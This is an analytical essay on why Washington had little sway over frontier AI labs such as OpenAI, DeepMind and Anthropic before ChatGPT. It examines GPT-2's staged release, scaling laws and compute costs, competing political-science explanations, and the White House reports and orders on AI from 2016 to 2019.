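# Why the US government had little influence on frontier AI before ChatGPT

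## The decisions the labs made before ChatGPT, and the means Washington had to influence them

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its time. Between 2015 and late 2022 a few private laboratories led its development: OpenAI in San Francisco, Google, the London company DeepMind (which Google had bought) and, from 2021, Anthropic. They decided which models to build, how large to make them, whose money to accept and when to let the public use them. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that more than a million people tried it within five days.

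Before ChatGPT, the White House published AI strategies, congressional committees held hearings, and agencies funded research, but almost none of this imposed legal duties backed by penalties. Washington's influence depended on which decisions shaped the technology and whether any government tool could have affected them.

### Language models and compute

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers start with a neural network, essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, and run huge amounts of human writing through it. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's loss is its average error over many such predictions.

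OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on this task alone, using 40 gigabytes of text from the web. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model could then also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree. Developers had usually needed thousands of labelled examples to adapt a model to each new job. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could often pick up a task from a written instruction and a few dozen examples in its input, with no further training.

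Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,600 days to train GPT-3, compared with tens of days for GPT-2.

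### The decisions, 2014 to 2022

- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a reported price of $400 million to $500 million. The deal reportedly came on condition that Google set up an ethics board, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*.
- December 2015: A group of technology investors and researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Private donors, among them Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud business, committed $1 billion, as OpenAI (2015) announced. By Kahn's account the founders feared that Google, with DeepMind in hand, might monopolise artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any cognitive task a person can do.
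- February to November 2019: OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from a small version to the full model.
- March 2019: OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. In explaining the change, OpenAI (2019) cited the billions of dollars it would have to invest in computing and staff.
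- July 2019: Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, as OpenAI (2019) announced.
- January and May 2020: OpenAI researchers published the scaling-laws paper, then the paper on GPT-3.
- Early 2021: Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of research, his sister Daniela and at least nine other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The $124 million came from private investors, as Anthropic (2021) reported, and Anthropic later announced a second round of $580 million.
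- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. Early testers had not known what to talk to it about, and the company had for a while turned to other chatbots. Greg Brockman, its president, told Kahn that the public release was almost a last throw.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

The release of GPT-2 is the clearest case before ChatGPT of a lab considering whether a model was safe to publish. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It instead published a version about 8% of the full size. According to MIT Technology Review, the company did not settle on the term "staged release" until May. The term meant publishing larger and larger versions, with time after each to see what people did with it. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with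 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI set its own criteria for release. Its May update listed, among other things, how easily users could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would replicate it, what uses had come to light and what outside experts thought. The list included no legal requirements. By November, the full model's text had scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a survey by Cornell University researchers, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

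In its February announcement, OpenAI asked governments to monitor the effects of AI and measure how fast its capabilities were advancing, so that labs and officials would have better evidence for such decisions. In June the company testified in Congress about synthetic media, and in August it said that discussions with policymakers would help inform its next step. Officials therefore had a chance to persuade OpenAI, and someone may have done so, but the releases went ahead in the order the company had planned.

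A lab acting alone could delay only its own model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model five times the size. The AI company Hugging Face and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI were among the developers that chose to copy OpenAI's caution. A federal rule could have covered every developer in the United States, willing or not, but it would have had much less effect on developers abroad.

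### Why progress came to depend on money and chips

Scaling laws are measured regularities: a model's loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the results lay on smooth curves. For compute, the fitted curve was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute, divided in the best way between a bigger model and more training, and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is small, so improvement is expensive. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving it would take roughly a million times as much. The design of the network mattered far less. The researchers could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and shift the loss by only a few percent.

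A lab could therefore train small models cheaply, fit the curve, and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it. The lab could give investors this estimate in advance, which is unusual in research.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, classes such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems. A lower loss also does not necessarily make a model more useful. GPT-3 tested both whether the trend would continue and whether the larger model would be more capable. Brown and colleagues found that the trend held, with only slight deviation, over a further hundredfold increase in compute. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had scored 63%. GPT-3 scored 76%, and 86% when it was first shown worked examples. It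 still did poorly on some tests of reading and inference.

GPT-3 also showed how much cost had begun to limit the research. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. When the researchers found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, they did not retrain the model, because it would have cost too much. A participant quoted in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work on this scale to experiments at large particle accelerators, which governments generally pay for.

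OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about compute well before 2020. In June 2017 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told colleagues by email that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, to 5,000, and estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. OpenAI (2024) published these emails during a lawsuit that Musk had brought against it. Because the company chose which ones to release, they are poor evidence of who behaved well in that dispute, but they are much better evidence of what OpenAI thought it needed in 2017, since they were written at the time. According to Fortune (2019), a nonprofit was at a particular disadvantage because it paid market rates for computing time, while labs inside big cloud companies did not.

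The turn to private capital in 2019 came before the scaling laws. The 2020 papers added numbers that people outside the labs could read. Ben Buchanan, later an AI adviser in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 were enough to convince him and others about to join the administration that computing power was what mattered. By 2022 OpenAI was projecting spending of $416 million on computing and data and $89 million on staff, according to documents Kahn saw.

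### The levers

A policy lever is a means by which government can change a lab's decisions. Six are relevant here.

| Lever | How it works | Lab decisions within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Congress pays for research or for public computing facilities, with conditions | Who paid for OpenAI's growth in 2019; what a lab trained with the money |
| Purchasing | An agency buys a model or service and writes requirements into the contract | What a lab built into GPT-3 or its successors, and how it tested them |
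| Regulation | A statute or agency rule creates a duty with a penalty | The size of GPT-3; the release dates of GPT-2 and ChatGPT |
| Export controls | The government forbids or licenses sales of listed goods and technology to foreign buyers | Whether users abroad got access to a model |
| Merger review | Antitrust agencies examine an acquisition and can challenge it | Google's purchase of DeepMind; possibly Microsoft's investment in OpenAI |
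| Required disclosure | A lab must report its training runs or test results | None directly, but officials could have known about GPT-3 or ChatGPT before the public did |

Some of these tools were easier to use than others. Antitrust agencies already had the power to review mergers, but they look for harm to competition, and DeepMind was a young foreign company with a one-page website when Google bought it in 2014. Limiting the size of training runs would have required new legal authority, and before 2020 legislators had little published evidence for choosing size as the thing to limit. Export controls restrict sales to foreigners, so when the Biden administration applied them to advanced chips for China in October 2022, American labs could still buy the same chips at home.

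At least one founder had in mind government funding, one of the means Washington had to influence the labs. In July 2017 Brockman set out OpenAI's path in an email to Musk and Sutskever: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". The email shows that the people arranging private ownership did not see it as the only possible outcome, though it is not evidence that anyone had raised the idea of a government project with an official. Buchanan later described AI as a revolutionary technology that came almost entirely from the private sector.

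### What would count as a limited role

The claim that the federal role was limited should be one that evidence could contradict. It holds if federal acts never, or almost never, changed what a frontier lab trained, how large the model was, who paid for it, or when the lab released it.

"Changed" means that the lab would have done something else without the act. The act need not have legal force. A phone call from an official that led a lab to postpone a model would count, but a statute that required only what labs were already doing would not. This section excludes general conditions such as patent law and decades of federal grants for computer science. They helped make the whole industry possible, but counting them would mean that Washington had steered every technology developed in the United States.

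The US government passed this test in 2026, when it issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, announced the suspension.

Washington had an AI policy before ChatGPT, including strategies, budgets and hearings. Its influence on the labs is much harder to check. OpenAI's testimony in June 2019 is part of the policy record, but it would count as influence only if it had changed how OpenAI released the later versions of GPT-2. Nothing OpenAI published about those releases suggests that it did.

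The public record is better on the labs' investors and release dates, which they announced, than on their decisions not to train a model, which they seldom made public. If an official ever talked a lab out of training one, the evidence is more likely to be in the memories of the people involved than in any document.

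## The explanations offered, and what each one predicts

Washington's small role in frontier AI is consistent with nearly every explanation offered for it. OpenAI would have set GPT-2's release dates by itself whether officials did not understand language models, had not noticed them, or had decided to leave them alone. The explanations differ in what they predict about other matters, such as what officials said when they declined to act, which parts of government did act, and what Congress did after ChatGPT became widely known.

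Six explanations are common, and several may be true at once. Other writers reject the premise and say the government was involved all along.

### Timing

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when people could still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

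The early half of the dilemma fits GPT-2 well. In 2019 even OpenAI did not know how people would misuse the model, and it staggered the release partly to find out. The late half fits ChatGPT, which had a large investor behind it and reached a mass audience within days.

Another explanation is the pacing problem, the claim that law changes too slowly to keep up with technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures are gridlocked, agencies are slow to revise their rules and courts are slower still. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. In the introduction to the book containing that chapter (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, eds., 2011), Andrew Askland gives the example of privacy rules written for a technology that has since changed. If Congress had begun drafting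 a limit based on GPT-2 when OpenAI announced that model, it would have had fifteen months before the release of the paper on GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large.

More knowledge would ease the Collingridge dilemma, and faster procedures would ease the pacing problem, but neither problem makes control impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that history refutes the strongest form of the dilemma. It shows that strong means of controlling a risk can make up for weak knowledge of it, and vice versa. Nobody could calculate the chance of a nuclear meltdown with much confidence, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in layers of protection. Biologists knew even less about the danger when they began splicing DNA in the early 1970s, but researchers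 observed a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then continued under tighter laboratory rules. The article attributes such successes largely to public funding, which gave agencies leverage over the work, and to the small number of researchers, who mostly knew one another.

Before ChatGPT, only a handful of organisations trained the largest AI models, on clusters that were expensive and hard to hide from their suppliers. Recombinant DNA research also involved a small number of groups when scientists agreed to a moratorium, but it was publicly funded, and the AI labs themselves were not. Government ignorance alone is therefore a poor explanation of why nothing like that moratorium happened in AI.

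Collingridge did not think that ignorance justified waiting, either. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to skip his remedies. He wanted societies to favour decisions they could correct cheaply and to keep several technical options open. He also distrusted systems made of a few very large units that depend on specialised, costly infrastructure, because such systems are hard to change. Large training clusters were becoming units of this kind from 2019 on, and an official could have seen that without knowing what the models would do.

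The timing explanation works much better for some missing rules than for others. It explains why there were no limits on model size, since no one could have defended a particular number in 2018. But it hardly explains why there was no duty to report large training runs. Congress could easily have repealed such a duty, and the reports would have supplied the missing knowledge. OpenAI itself had asked governments to collect such evidence. If timing was the main obstacle, officials who turned down stronger measures should at least have tried this weaker one. If the pacing problem is the explanation, there should also be bills or draft rules on large models that the technology overtook.

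### Attention

Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask why governments take up some problems and leave others alone. The American scholar John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that three things develop more or less independently, which he called streams. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, sets them out:

- The problem stream is the process by which people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with.
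- The policy stream is the work of analysts and officials on proposals, most of which wait for years.
- The politics stream is made up of elections, public mood and the pressure of organised groups.

A proposal has a chance when the three come together in a "policy window", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, try to have a proposal ready when the window opens.

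GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, during a pandemic and a presidential campaign. Some researchers saw a problem in it, but other issues filled the politics stream, and no one had written a proposal that was ready for a vote.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that the long quiet periods in policy occur because governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe small communities of specialists that handle most issues out of public view, thousands of them in parallel, with policy changing by small adjustments. A "policy monopoly" exists when a single interest, supported by a widely accepted idea, dominates such a community. Congress and the president take up only a few issues at a time. When they take one up, newcomers who do not share the specialists' assumptions get involved, and policy can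 change abruptly.

Their example is crime in the late 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings on the subject all rose together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention then moved to other issues, but the new programmes stayed.

Scholars of this theory make more careful claims than its popular version, which holds that policy doesn't change without a focusing event and that ChatGPT was that event for AI. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful. ChatGPT's release was sudden, but it struck people because it worked, not because it did harm. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to a sandpile, in which a landslide can follow from one blow or from grains that fall one at a time,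 so a single large shock is not required. Signé reports Thomas Birkland's finding that even real disasters do not automatically create an opportunity for policy change. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them and whether the cause of the harm is clear.

Baumgartner and colleagues treat getting onto the agenda as necessary but not sufficient for major change. Later versions of Kingdon's theory add a second window, for the decision itself, in which vetoes and party majorities matter more than public interest does. Attention can fade before that window opens. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes how much the mood had changed two years after a Senate hearing at which senators and witnesses proposed licensing and audits for AI.

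Some direct evidence about AI comes from the political scientist Daniel Schiff, who studied whether attention to AI in Congress followed attention on social media. By Signé's account it did, but only when the public was discussing AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics had no such effect, even though policymakers themselves were talking about ethics more and more. The finding is about what Congress discussed rather than what it enacted, but it suggests that public alarm about powerful models, had there been any in 2020, might not have drawn Congress's attention.

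If a lack of attention was all that held the government back, binding rules should follow soon after ChatGPT. The more careful version of the theory predicts only that the number of hearings and bills will rise sharply, and that laws will pass where someone already has a proposal and a majority for it. The two versions make the same prediction for 2019 but differ on 2025.

### Capacity

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own agency for studying new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. Its staff wrote reports for committees on subjects that members could not be expected to master. A new majority that wanted to cut spending stopped its funding in 1995, twenty years before OpenAI was founded. When GPT-2 appeared, members could still ask the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office, but both have many other duties.

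Congress is also short of people who understand the technology. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says that staff who ask him for help typically tell him their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no further direction. He is describing recent years, when AI was already, in his phrase, "in their face", so his account is weaker evidence for the years before ChatGPT, when fewer bosses may have wanted to act. The bosses he describes wanted to act before a lack of knowledge became a problem, which would make that lack a better explanation for slow or clumsy action than for inaction.

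The old office might not have helped even if it had survived. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, formal technology assessments have rarely informed collective decisions in advance, although their founders hoped they would. Assessors moved to questions they could answer, or the assessment became a procedural requirement. The office might well have written a good report on language models in 2020, but someone in Congress would still have had to read it and want to act.

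Unlike the attention theory, the capacity theory predicts that parts of the government with technical people would have acted earlier and more precisely than Congress did. The October 2022 controls on advanced chips for China look like an example. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts WIRED reporting that traces much of the work to a few people, including Ben Buchanan, who had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. But these people also had strong views about China, and it is hard to say how much their views or their technical knowledge would have achieved alone. If Congress lacked capacity, its bills would mostly order studies and set up commissions, and few would name a kind of model and attach a duty to it.

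### Doctrine

On this account, Washington held back from regulating AI as a deliberate policy. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, traces the approach in *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years*. From the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission distinguished basic telephone service, which it regulated as a monopoly, from "enhanced" computer services, which it left largely alone. Congress kept much of that division in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead and that the internet should grow as "a market driven arena, not a regulated industry".

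The framework preferred soft law, meaning guidance, workshops, codes of practice and other instruments that carry no penalties. AI ran on the same computers and networks as the internet, and in Thierer's account it received the same treatment. Barack Obama spoke in 2016 of "a relatively light touch", and the first Trump administration told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI. Thierer emphasizes this continuity, reasonably, because the two administrations agreed on little else.

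He also approves of it. Search engines, social media and smartphones were, in his phrase, "born free" instead of "born in regulatory captivity", and he sees the growth of those industries as a reason to give AI the same freedom. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the same decades built up a regulatory debt, which grows when a government stretches old laws over new technologies instead of writing suitable ones. Their example is the export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026, which ended within weeks through informal negotiation.

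Both sides describe a policy that lasted a generation, but they judge it by different standards. Thierer judges it by how well the industry grew, though American technology companies also had a vast home market and, as Glickman argues below, a good deal of federal help. Ramzanali and Lenhart judge it by whether the government can act properly when it decides it must.

It is unclear whether officials deliberately chose restraint for frontier models, as they did for driverless cars. Under Obama, the Department of Transportation considered requiring some form of approval before companies could put automated vehicles on the market, but took no formal action. It then issued guidance in numbered versions, like software, which Thierer compares to friendly advice. Evidence of a similar choice about language models would be a proposal to license large training runs, or require companies to report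 them, that someone in government weighed and rejected. If no such proposal exists, the doctrine may have reached frontier AI simply because nobody asked whether a policy for online shopping suited it. The doctrine would still explain the outcome, but Thierer could not then credit officials with a judgment about these models.

If the doctrine was the main cause, it should also have kept limiting regulation after ChatGPT drew attention to AI. The new interest should have produced more guidance and voluntary promises, with binding rules only where officials openly gave up the old approach or where another tradition, such as national security, already allowed them. Governments that never adopted the doctrine should have acted sooner on the same technology. Thierer contrasts the American approach with those of China and the European Union.

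### Interests and the China race

A simpler explanation is that companies did not want rules and had the means to prevent them. Their best-known argument was that Congress should not impose rules because they would slow American labs but not Chinese ones. China would then take the lead, they said, and an authoritarian government would control the most important technology of the age.

China's government gave the argument some basis in 2017, when it published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg used the argument before the Senate in 2018, warning that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Ramzanali and Lenhart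 note that in 2026 Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

The argument rests on two disputable assumptions. The first is that a rule would slow the labs appreciably, which a limit on training might do but a duty to disclose probably would not. The second is that China is running the same race. Transformer's article disputes this, arguing that China's main AI strategy is about spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with influence on Biden's China policy.

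This explanation is harder to apply to the years before ChatGPT, because most of the clear cases of companies citing China to oppose AI rules come from 2023 or later. Zuckerberg's testimony is earlier but concerned facial recognition. In the article's one early example from a frontier lab, the company cited China to ask for more federal involvement. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017, the same year as Brockman's email, that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

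Companies also cannot have defeated a binding rule for large models if nobody in Congress had drafted one by 2022. A defender of the lobbying explanation could plausibly reply that legislators do not bother to draft bills they expect to lose, but there is no way to count bills that nobody wrote.

Fear of China led to some rules and prevented others. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the October 2022 controls followed. The interests explanation therefore predicts restrictions on sales abroad but no duties on American labs. Once such duties were proposed, it also predicts identifiable company opposition at the point where the proposals failed.

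### Displacement

Before ChatGPT, people in Washington who worried about AI mostly worried about biased algorithms, facial recognition, deepfakes, lost jobs and self-driving cars, which took some of the attention that frontier models might have received. They had good reasons, since police forces were already using facial recognition, while GPT-2 could do little more than write passable essays. Even OpenAI's testimony to Congress in 2019 was about synthetic media.

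The breadth of the term "artificial intelligence" made this easier. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among the technologies whose names cover so many different things that debate about them becomes confused and rules aimed at them apply to too much or too little. A committee could hear excellent testimony about hiring software and reasonably believe it had dealt with AI, even if no one had discussed frontier models.

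Displacement requires that one topic crowded out another, not just that attention was elsewhere. Facial recognition may equally have brought people into AI policy who would otherwise have ignored it, leaving some of them better prepared for ChatGPT. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* finds economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI especially prominent in the American debate. Concern that a general-purpose model might do serious damage does not fit easily into any of them.

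Another paper by Schiff, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, is evidence against the idea that ethical topics took up the government's energy. It finds a striking amount of ethics in the emerging federal agenda on AI, but the broad statements often did not become specific policies. Events and indicators that highlighted social harms received little attention compared with economic and geopolitical ones. Schiff suggests that the ethical proposals may have been technically hard or politically unwelcome, and that agencies had limited room to act.

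If the main reason was that other AI topics displaced frontier models on the government's agenda, those topics should have received the binding federal rules that frontier models did not. If biased algorithms and facial recognition also got little beyond statements of principle, something other than the choice of topic was limiting federal action.

### The objection that government was never absent

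Susannah Glickman's *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* makes the main case against the premise that the government had little influence. Published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, it argues that the American technology industry has depended on government intervention since it began. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for information processing that turned AI from a few small projects into a large field. When companies gave up on speech recognition or language processing because profits looked distant, federal money kept the work going. Until recently, she writes, it paid for most AI research. Decades of defence spending and trade policy also went into the cheap, powerful chips that modern AI depends on. Glickman counts "extremely permissive" antitrust policy as support too.

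The institute's own essay extends the argument to the years of light regulation. It argues that under Clinton the government reduced its direct investment and promoted technology companies in other ways, mainly by removing obstacles to their growth. It treats "permissionless innovation", the slogan of the time, as a form of industrial policy. The essay adds that the government is one of the largest buyers of AI, with an estimated $3.3 billion of AI-related contracts in 2022.

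Much of this is right, and it shows that private talent did not build the industry alone. But enabling an industry is different from steering a lab's decisions. The chip subsidies of the 1980s helped make GPT-3 possible but did not affect how large OpenAI made it. The total value of federal contracts also does not show whether any agency wrote a condition that changed a frontier model.

The distinction between a permissive general rule and a specific outcome is hardest to draw in merger policy. A stricter antitrust regime might have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, so the permissive rule may have affected a particular lab's ownership, though it left the choice to Google.

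Glickman's history also describes a period when the government steered AI research. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which forbade the military to fund research without military applications. The Nixon administration also wanted practical results, and by 1975 defence funding for mathematics and computer science was at its lowest in two decades. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed researchers hard to produce work that looked close to practical use. Long-term and speculative projects lost their funding. Officials were able to change what AI researchers worked on because the researchers depended on federal grants.

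In 2019 OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money. AI Now's history is therefore strongest as an account of influence the government once had. It also gives some reason to think that the source of funds mattered more than any of the six explanations allows. The objection would hold against the narrower claim about steering only if the labs' own choices between 2015 and 2022 followed conditions attached to federal money.

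### Predictions to check

Some of the explanations are hard to tell apart. A memo against regulation could express a sincere doctrine or repeat what companies had asked for, and the wording may be identical. The best evidence for separating doctrine from interests would come from proposals that companies and officials disagreed about. Attention and capacity both predict few serious bills before 2022. The period after ChatGPT helps most with this pair, since attention rose within months while expertise takes years to build.

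| Explanation | What should be found if it mattered most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: Collingridge dilemma | Before 2020, officials said that they knew too little to set limits. After ChatGPT, those with a stake in the technology resisted control | Officials also passed up cheap, reversible steps such as reporting duties |
| Timing: pacing problem | Bills or draft rules on large models began early and the technology overtook them. Other governments were equally late | Nobody in Washington began a rule, or another government finished one in time |
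| Attention | Few hearings on large models before November 2022 and many afterwards, with binding rules soon following | Hearings and bills multiplied, but years passed without a binding federal law |
| Capacity | Bills ordered studies and set few duties. Agencies with technical staff acted first and more precisely | Well-staffed agencies did no more than Congress |
| Doctrine | Officials of both parties gave reasons for restraint and turned down specific proposals. Restraint survived the surge of attention | No one considered rules for large models, or restraint vanished as soon as the public took notice |
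| Interests | Identifiable proposals failed after companies opposed them. Fear of China led to export limits but no duties on American labs | There was no proposal to oppose before 2022, or labs asked for rules and still did not get them |
| Displacement | Congress was busy with bias, facial recognition, deepfakes, jobs and cars, and passed binding rules on them | Those topics received no binding rules either |
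| Government never absent (AI Now) | Conditions on federal money or contracts changed what labs trained or released | Labs made the same choices that they would have made without the conditions |

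## What the White House and agencies wrote from 2016 to 2022

Between October 2016 and October 2022, the executive branch and one federal commission produced six main texts on AI: a report, an executive order, a budget-office memo, the commission's final report, drafts of a risk framework and a set of principles. This section examines who had to follow each one, whether it mentioned general or frontier systems, and whether it addressed how developers build models.

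### The Obama report, October 2016

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public workshops on AI, asked for written comments and received 161. One workshop was on safety and control, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong. That October the administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies. The report consisted of analysis and recommendations, so it was not binding.

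The Council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, the report's term for AGI, was at least decades away. It judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent systems "should have little impact on current policy".

The Council gave an argument for this as well as a forecast. It wrote that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on longer-term ones. This is a fairly good argument, because it doesn't depend on the forecast being right. But it assumes that any measure worth taking if general AI might arrive soon is also worth taking if it won't, and a duty to report large training runs is arguably an exception.

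In the report's cover letter, two senior officials called machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of such machines by 2040. The Council described such predictions as highly uncertain and did not try to reconcile the survey with the letter.

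The Council did recommend a weak form of reporting. Most basic AI research was still public, but the Council warned that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and progress harder to follow. It therefore recommended that its AI subcommittee track milestones and report on them to senior officials, and that industry keep the government updated, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". The recommendation to industry had no deadline, required format or penalty. Officials had thought of the easy, reversible step that the timing explanation predicts, but they left it voluntary for companies.

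The milestone that researchers at the workshops named most often was transfer learning, in which what a model learns on one task carries over to others. In the Council's example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish could then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. Another suggested milestone was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. GPT-2 showed a weak version of both in 2019, and GPT-3 a much stronger one in 2020. Anyone still using the 2016 list would have had good reason to brief senior officials, but no such briefing is publicly known.

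The Council reported a general consensus among commenters that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time". They wanted agencies to adapt existing rules instead. This is the closest these documents come to showing officials considering and rejecting controls on AI research, but the Council's report describes no specific proposal.

Most of the chapter on regulation is about cars and drones. The Federal Aviation Administration's binding rule on small commercial drones had just taken effect, limiting them to daylight flights at or below 400 feet and within the operator's sight. So an administration that favoured light regulation could still write detailed rules for a new technology, at least where an agency already had authority over the product, but no agency had comparable authority over language models.

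Readers who worried about advanced AI disagreed about the report. MIRI called it "very promising" and singled out the recommendation to fund research on longer-term capabilities. This suggests that even worried researchers expected little from Washington at the time. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report likening AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a better comparison.

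### The staffing gap, 2017 to 2018

The science office shrank soon afterwards from more than a hundred staff to a few dozen. Its director left with President Obama in January 2017, and the Senate did not confirm a successor, Kelvin Droegemeier, until January 2019. Ed Felten and Terah Lyons, who had led work on the AI report, also left the government.

During those two years OpenAI's leaders were planning its move from nonprofit to company. The empty offices probably don't explain Washington's absence, because the office, when fully staffed, had concluded that superintelligence should hardly affect policy. A full staff would have had to change its mind before doing anything about OpenAI. The vacancies more plausibly ended the monitoring, which required people who remembered the milestones and could phone the labs. Some policy work continued. In May 2018 the White House invited companies to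 a summit on AI and set up a Select Committee of senior officials to coordinate work on it.

### Executive Order 13859, February 2019

President Trump signed the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 11 February 2019. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 14 February, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2 and asked governments to monitor the technology.

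Every duty in the order fell on federal agencies. Agencies that funded research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets. All agencies had to look for data and models that they could open to outside researchers, and six of them, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, had to give AI projects priority on their high-performance computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to plan federal work on AI standards. Under its last section, the order created no new rights that private parties could enforce in court.

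The order has no provision on general AI or large models. It defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which, read literally, excludes a model that a private lab trained with private money. The wording was probably careless, since the section on regulation plainly concerns private industry, but it shows that the drafters were thinking mainly of federal investment.

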